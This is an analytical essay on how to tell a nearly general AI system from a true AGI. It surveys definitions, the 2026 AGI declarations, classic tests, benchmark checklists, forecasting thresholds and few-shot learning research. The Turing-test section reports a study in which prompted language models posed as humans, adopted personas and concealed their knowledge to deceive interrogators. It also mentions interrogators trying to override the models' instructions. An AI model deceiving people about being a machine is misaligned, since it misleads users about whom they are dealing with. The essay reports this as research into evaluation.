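# Observable criteria for telling a near-AGI system from a true AGI system

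## What separates "nearly general" from "general", and what a criterion has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do any intellectual task people can, about as efficiently as they can. A near-AGI system matches people on most tested tasks but lacks at least one ability that general intelligence requires. The difference mattered little when AI programs played chess or sorted photographs, but the strongest systems now pass many of the exams people take, and researchers disagree about what, if anything, those systems still lack.

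Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes the book's definition, which already required a general system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

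### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual force and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

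Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra and pointed to the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. He had made such an announcement before (TechSpot, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

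The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) criticizes both men for not specifying a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society, a research association, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Astra's scores were uneven. It reached 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers cannot explain. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

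The Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. So only the formalisation and verification are evidence about Astra.

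Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, added that a high benchmark score shows that a system does well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. Her point holds for any single benchmark, but several criteria, each aimed at a different weakness, might do better together.

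### Four definitions and one imagined system

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) reviews nine attempts to define AGI or something close to it. The broadest, from Legg and Goertzel, is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and her colleagues object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. If "people" means humanity as a whole, the machine must match both the best mathematician and the best novelist, which no person does. If it means one ordinary adult, a system could qualify despite large gaps in its abilities, since every adult has some.

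*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to have at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition, and covers ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. A system takes adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people, and a score of 100% means it is an AGI.

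ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition puts learning first, so a system gets no credit for existing knowledge alone.

OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard. It requires highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues grant that this offers a possible yardstick, but point out that some tasks associated with intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom may prevent a capable system from doing some jobs. Rebecca Johnson goes further, arguing that wages, regulation and institutions determine which work is valuable, so a system could meet the definition, or stop meeting it, without itself changing.

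Suppose a company builds a system for office work. It does most paid jobs better than the people who hold them, without supervision, and it outscores educated adults on reasoning, knowledge and language. But it retains nothing from one day to the next, and to learn an unfamiliar skill it needs ten thousand worked examples and another round of training, where a new employee would need an afternoon.

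| Definition | Is the office system an AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any intellectual task people can do | Depends on the list of tasks | It does the familiar ones; it cannot learn a colleague's new procedure by tomorrow |
| The range of a well-educated adult | No | It scores nothing on long-term memory, so it cannot reach 100% |
| Human-like efficiency at learning any skill | No | Ten thousand examples against one afternoon |
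| Most economically valuable work | Yes | It outperforms people at most paid jobs, however it came by the skills |

If the company adds a reliable long-term memory and changes nothing else, the system could now meet the educated-adult definition but still fail the one based on learning efficiency. Two people who agree on every fact about this machine could therefore disagree about whether it is an AGI.

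### Generality and level of performance

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two quantities as one. Morris and colleagues separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). Their grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality, with examples from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
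|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
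| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

The pocket calculator is the usual example of a system that is superhuman but narrow. Musser describes it that way in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and describes the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. Their example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than the world's leading scientists can.

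The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. A Competent AGI must reach the median of such adults on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. They place OpenAI's economic threshold two levels higher, at Virtuoso, so people who say "AGI" may mean quite different levels on the same scale.

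The grid grades performance in six steps but generality in only two, though, so it gives little help in telling a nearly general system from a general one. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the DeepMind proposal doesn't specify which tasks, or how many, a system must be able to do to count as general. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too. Yet they also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These statements are consistent only if someone decides which failures are too specialised to matter, and most of the problem lies in making that decision.

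Some researchers have tried to separate near-AGI from AGI with numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) distinguishes "Baby AGI" from "Full AGI". To reach Baby AGI, a system must, among other conditions, improve in several domains at a rate per unit of resources above a published threshold, and extend itself to at least one new family of tools. To reach Full AGI, it must sustain both its upkeep and its expansion. An auditor could check conditions like these. However, the thresholds are defaults that can be tightened for each domain, and their precision is no reason to think that general intelligence begins there.

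### The view that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of the time already had the property that matters, generality. Earlier systems did one task or a fixed set chosen by engineers. Language models handled any topic people write about online, many kinds of task, several kinds of input and dozens of languages, and they could take on a new task from a description. The argument rests mainly on that last ability, because it extends a model's range from anything in its training data to anything a user can describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people still recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far surpassed it.

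Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still held this view after Astra's release. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a broad range of other tasks. The link is looser in people, because some patients with brain damage lose the use of words but can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities.

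Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They first argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of working, or superiority to people, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. They then weigh evidence in tiers, from conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries. They judge that current models have cleared every tier but the last, which few people clear either. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

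The opponents mostly accept the list of achievements but dispute what it shows. Marcus rejected the 2023 essay at once, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Morris and colleagues answered that breadth must be paired with a matching standard of performance, and placed the essay's conception of AGI at their "Emerging" level. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

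Bach's standard is well above the human one, so a system could miss it and still be general in the ordinary sense. But his and Goertzel's complaints point to two abilities, efficient learning and invention, that a list of topics and exam results does not measure. The 2023 essay makes a good case that language models are not narrow, but whether they are fully general depends on what they still cannot do.

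### Terms for describing a test

A task is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in a system's training data. The term means little unless it is clear how the task differs. A crossword with new clues has new content but familiar rules, while a game with unknown rules is new in both. Contamination is the opposite. The test's content, or closely similar material, is in the training data, so the system may be recalling answers.

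In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its input, such as instructions or a conversation. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Few-shot learning is learning a concept or task from a few examples. For instance, a user might show a language model four sentences rewritten in an invented style and ask it to rewrite a fifth. This is also in-context learning, because the examples are in the input. If engineers retrained the model on the same four sentences, that would still be few-shot learning, but not in-context learning, because the weights would change.

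A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. It may store notes, run programs, search the web or shorten a long history to fit the model's input limit. The same model can score very differently with different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

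A score therefore describes the model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose its parts, which may not be separable anyway, and because a bare model would not perform as the deployed product does. They admit that this makes the same model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, as when a system looks up historical dates online and a test of memory becomes a test of searching. They ask that, at a minimum, the people in the comparison group have the same tools.

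### Necessary, sufficient and discriminating criteria

A criterion is necessary if every general system meets it, and sufficient if only general systems do. Writers on AGI often confuse the two. The online post *a bad definition of agi* identifies an example in the educated-adult definition. It is easy to believe that some AGIs would score 100% on the definition's tests, but a lower score counts against a system only if all AGIs would score 100%, which is a much stronger claim. The post questions that claim, partly because the testers switch off external tools when they measure long-term memory. A general system that kept its memories in files would then fail because of how it was built.

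A criterion can be wrong in two ways. It gives a false pass when a near-general system meets it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe how this happens with professional exams. When a person passes a medical exam, examiners can assume the person is competent well beyond the questions asked, but developers may have tuned a model narrowly to that type of question. The models of 2023 passed such exams without being fit to practise. A criterion gives a false fail when a general system, or an ordinary person, does not meet it. Chen and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A criterion that required working hands would have excluded him.

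Few criteria are strictly necessary or sufficient, so it also matters whether a criterion is discriminating, that is, whether general and near-general systems get different results on it. A ratio expresses this:

P(pass | general) ÷ P(pass | near-general)

Suppose that general systems pass some test 95% of the time and near-general ones 90%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. If near-general systems pass only 10% of the time and general ones still pass 95%, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. A failure on this harder test is even stronger evidence, because it divides the odds by 18 (90% against 5%). Holding a sensible conversation may well be necessary for general intelligence, but it no longer distinguishes general systems from near-general ones, because both can do it.

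Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but investigators can look for false fails fairly easily by giving the test to people. Burnell and colleagues propose as a human baseline a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions as the machine. If many of them fail, the criterion is too strict to be a necessary condition. False passes are harder to detect because there is no agreed collection of near-general systems to try a criterion on. An investigator has to find a system that meets the criterion, then look for something it cannot do that people with the same score do easily.

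## Imitation tests, showcase tasks and checklists

The oldest proposals for recognising general intelligence choose one demanding task and wait for a machine to do it. They all rely on the same argument:

1. Only a system with general intelligence can do task T.
2. This system does T.
3. Therefore this system has general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Observers can usually agree on whether the machine did the task, but they disagree about the AGI-complete assumption, which is the claim that only a general system could have done it.

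The term "AGI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" from computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain class and every other problem in that class can be translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how the translation works. Nobody has done this for a task called AGI-complete, and the label usually means only that it is hard to imagine a narrow system doing the task.

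### Chess, conversation and predicting the next word

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI became popular among researchers who thought their field had lost sight of its original goal, partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue.

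The same happened with other tasks. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* observes that few people now regard the best systems for computer vision, language understanding and autonomous driving as generally intelligent. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a cycle in which a critic finds simple tasks that a new AI fails and declares that they require true intelligence. A later model then does them, and the critic finds others.

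Open conversation is a better candidate than chess because an interrogator can raise any problem that can be put into words. A puzzle in physics or a quarrel between neighbours can become a question, which is something like the computer scientist's translation of one problem into another. But the conversation is only as demanding as its questions, and five minutes about the weather requires very little of the system.

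Agüera y Arcas's claim that language is AGI-complete is strongest for next-word prediction, the task on which language models first train. Predicting the name that follows "the murderer is" on the last page of a detective novel, for example, requires solving the case. A perfect predictor of everything people write would need most human intellectual abilities. But real predictors are imperfect, and developers measure their average performance. If one word in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, a model that gets only those words wrong is still correct 99.9% of the time. Perfect prediction could therefore be AGI-complete even if prediction at the level any real system has reached is not.

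*A Definition of AGI* gives a general reason to be cautious about broad tasks: a system may solve them through "compensatory strategies", using a strength to cover for an ability it lacks. Deep Blue, for example, made up for lacking a grandmaster's judgement with speed.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing set no exact pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Researchers now usually apply a stricter standard, which requires that interrogators do no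 better than chance.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median length of eight messages. In a third experiment, 205 other people from Prolific played 396 fifteen-minute games.

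Some models received a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

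| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

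All three models passed when they had the persona. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its five-minute games across the two studies.

Such a result might once have settled the question, but it persuades few researchers today, and the experiment's details help explain why. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness did not know something, so a machine had to hide what it knew to win. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is far more capable. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73% without making the model more intelligent. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

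Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain a machine's success, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than the actual person about half the time. They still conclude that the game tests humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. The game produces false fails as well as false passes. Real people lost almost three-quarters of their games against GPT-4.5, and a general system that refused to lie about being a machine would lose every time.

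The test could be harder. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did so. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges, prizes for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback.

### Invention, coffee, a degree and a job

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001, naming it after Ada Lovelace, who held that computers originate nothing. To pass, a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions, even with time to study the machine. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, so the result of a hardware fault doesn't count.

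Modern neural networks make this condition too easy to meet. Engineers know how a language model calculates each word, but they often cannot explain why it wrote a particular limerick, so even a bad limerick can meet the condition. Because the result depends as much on the designers' understanding as on the machine's ability, a general system would begin to fail the test if researchers learned to explain its every output, even though it had lost no ability.

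The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine has to find the kitchen, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance. Most adults can do this, and memorised facts alone are not enough. But a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee in nearly any home and do little else. A general system without a body would fail the test, as would a highly intelligent person with severe paralysis.

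Physical tests of this kind have become less common because robots struggle with them. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it was clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean a system that could do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

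In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students, and earns a degree. A degree takes several years and covers many subjects, so a machine is unlikely to pass with a single trick. However, a language model may already have been trained on the textbooks. Its degree would then show what it already knew, but not the ability to learn that a human student's degree also shows. Many adults have no degree, so failing the test would be weak evidence that a system isn't general.

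Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the share of jobs they can do acceptably. Separate programs for each occupation could together match the score of one general system. Nilsson saw that engineers could raise the score this way, so he argued for a single educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

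### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Checklists combine dissimilar tasks because a system may be able to fake or specialise its way through any single one. Doing this for ten tasks should be much harder. Such lists date back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, among other things. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) turned a list of five tasks into a wager on whether an AI could do three of them.

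The best-known list is a later bet. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and said that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected AI to reach eight by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. In shortened form, the tasks are:

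1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
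5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

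The system must do the writing and discovery in tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. They describe four of the ten tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

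A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it.

The panel has until after the end of 2027, so there is no official tally. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved was "approximately zero". The next day, after Astra's release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but did not prove AGI, and that as far as he knew no AI had done any of the ten. Gleem reproduces this post in *On Progress Toward AGI*. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a second-hand summary from a few days later, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two, but his own posts are better evidence of his view.

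Zero now looks too low. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes task 10 look feasible, which is what the bet asks, although the amended terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Task 9 is more debatable because the judges would have to decide how much Alpöge contributed and whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery.

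Astra's results on unfamiliar games are the closest evidence for task 4. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But those games are small puzzles, and the bet covers "almost any new video game".

Creative work appears further from the standard. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check of earlier predictions, judged in August that AI could probably already make a simple game from a short prompt, but not yet a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best human ones. Several of the other tasks include conditions such as "reliably" and "bug-free", which no single demonstration can establish.

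### Metaculus' two thresholds

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system and, in a separate question, when someone will announce a "general" one. These two questions are the closest thing to an official boundary between near-AGI and AGI. Each has four requirements, which in their long-standing wording are as follows.

| | Weakly general | General |
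|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% on interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
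| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions, using robotic hardware |

Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. This prevents a developer from joining separate specialist systems and calling the result general.

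No system had been accepted as meeting either threshold when forecasters last updated the estimates below. For the weak question, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records an earlier estimate of 18 October 2025. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 17 October 2027 in October 2025, and Metaculus showed 23 June 2028 by June 2026. For the general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave April 2033 in February 2026.

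The estimated date for weak AGI moved later while models improved rapidly. One trader on Manifold, a prediction market, bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the test includes *Montezuma's Revenge* and requires a unified system. Developers have little commercial reason to test their best models on a 1984 video game under these conditions, so the forecasts may partly reflect when someone will bother to run the test.

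The two lists also don't form a simple scale. Only the weak one limits how much a system may practice the game and SAT exams, so a system could meet the general list's higher threshold after enormous amounts of special training and still fail the weak one. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might count as general. The model car requirement creates the opposite problem, because a system could do any intellectual task people can and still lack the robotic skill to build the car.

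### One system, every item

Checklists have two common faults. Developers can meet the items one at a time with separate systems or special training, and some items are so difficult that almost nobody could do them.

One reader commenting on the post by Marcus and Brundage suggested that a specialised system like AlphaFold could achieve the Nobel-level discovery, since AlphaFold's developers had won a Nobel Prize that year. Another pointed out that the terms don't require a system to repeat its success, so someone could pick out a lucky one. Several objected that prize-winning books and discoveries are beyond nearly everyone. Forrester likewise thinks several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

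Difficulty remains a problem even with a threshold of eight. A system that fails all three prize-level tasks can score at most seven, so to pass it must produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery. Almost every person would fail, so failing the list is poor evidence that a system is only near-general.

A common reply to the first fault is to require one unmodified system to pass every item. Marcus and Brundage rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, arguing that people also need to see films before they can write good screenplays. A stricter rule would stop developers from swapping models between tasks, but they could still train one model for all ten in advance. Preventing that would require tasks the developers cannot foresee, as Andrew Ng proposes for his work-based Turing-AGI Test in *How to test for artificial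 general intelligence*.

Requiring a system to pass every item also has a drawback. Suppose a general system has a 95% chance of doing each of ten tasks, a near-general system has a 70% chance, and the results are independent.

| Pass mark | General system passes | Near-general system passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 98.8% | 38.3% | 2.6 |
| All 10 | 59.9% | 2.8% | 21 |

The stricter rule makes a pass about eight times stronger as evidence, but 40% of general systems now fail. The prize-level tasks add to these false fails, which could be reduced by using tasks that ordinary adults almost always complete.

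In practice the results would not be independent, because a near-general system that lacks a particular ability will tend to fail every task that needs it and may pass all the rest. The choice of tasks therefore matters more than the pass mark. If the office system described earlier gained prize-level writing, it could fail the video-game and scientific discovery tasks, pass the other eight, and still meet the threshold. Even requiring all ten would leave its memory untested, because no task checks whether a system retains a skill it learned a month earlier.

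## Learning unfamiliar concepts from a few examples

The few-shot criterion distinguishes a general system from a near-general one by whether it can learn a concept unlike anything in its training from a handful of examples and use it in new cases. Most showcase tasks instead measure what a system can already do. A person who sees a Segway for the first time can usually recognise the next one, sketch it, and guess what the handlebar is for. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes how people learn from fewer examples than machines and learn richer concepts, which they can use for more than recognising new examples.

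The argument for the criterion has three steps:

1. People can learn an unfamiliar concept from a few examples.
2. A system that only recombines its training data cannot.
3. Therefore success at such learning separates general systems from near-general ones.

People often make mistakes when learning unfamiliar concepts from a few examples, so a strict pass mark would fail many of them. In one experiment with unfamiliar handwritten characters, their accuracy was 57.3% after one example and 81.4% after four, according to *Concept Learning through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018).

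The claim about recombination is hard to make precise, because many concepts that seem new are combinations of familiar ones. A Segway, for example, consists of wheels, a platform and a handlebar, so a system that could only recombine what it had seen might still learn what a Segway is and pass the test.

Even if both premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. They imply that a successful system does more than recombine its training data, but such a system could still learn quickly in one narrow field and be useless elsewhere. The experiments that made few-shot learning a standard test produced such a program.

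### From handwriting to prompts

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) review experiments they published in 2015. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the main task, a participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Someone guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and might have done better if they had worked more slowly or been rewarded for accuracy.

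The systems first trained on 964 other characters from 30 alphabets. A simple neural network then got 13.5% of the problems wrong, a more elaborate one 8.0%, and the researchers' system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), 3.3%. BPL represents a character as a short program for drawing it with a pen, and infers from the image which program probably produced it.

Finding the matching image was one of five tasks. The others were to divide a character into strokes, draw new examples of it, invent characters that would fit an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent characters freely. On some of these tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's work from people's. They were right 52% of the time for new examples and 49% for characters invented to fit an unfamiliar alphabet, compared with 50% for guessing.

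BPL therefore learned new characters about as well as people do, but it could learn only characters. Its designers had built in much of the knowledge it needed, including the idea that a character is a sequence of strokes made of simpler parts. BPL shows that a system can pass a version of the criterion that tests only one type of concept without being a true AGI.

Other researchers mostly worked on the matching task and made it easier. Some mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and rotated the training characters to create more, about 4,800 in all. One successful network had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task. Networks have since improved, and *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes them as close to optimal at one-shot classification.

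In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. After that, "few-shot" usually meant that the prompt contained the examples. For instance, a prompt might give three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth sentence to translate.

However, GPT-3's training data already included a great deal of French. Lake and colleagues knew every character their programs had trained on, but GPT-3's users had no complete list of its training text. The three translations might teach the model something new, or they might only prompt it to use an ability it already had.

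### Three kinds of novelty

How much a success proves depends on what was new about the concept.

A **new surface** changes the appearance of something familiar. Pyth, for instance, is a programming language derived from Python. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which examples in the prompt raised models' accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to the models' knowledge of Python.

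A **new combination** puts familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way. In Chess960, the pieces move as usual but start in shuffled positions, so memorised openings help little. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses this game to test whether chess-playing networks can adapt.

A **new basic part** is a concept that the learner cannot assemble from what it already knows. For example, in a program, x = x + 1 is an instruction to increase a stored value by one, but in algebra it is absurd, because no number is one greater than itself. A mathematician in 1930 would have had to learn a new meaning for the equals sign to understand the instruction.

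Learning a new basic part would be the best evidence that a system does more than recombine, but it is very hard to show that a concept is new in this way to a model trained on most of the web. The developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so Sharma and Chopra argue that claims that something is out-of-distribution must rest on public signs of scarcity. They count projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They find 684,596 projects tagged for Python, 2,028 for a language called Brainfuck, and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. These counts make extensive training on the Shakespeare language unlikely, but eleven projects and a manual could be enough to introduce a model to its main ideas.

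Rare human languages have the same problem. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that grammars, dictionaries and sample texts are often online even for endangered languages, such as Kalamang.

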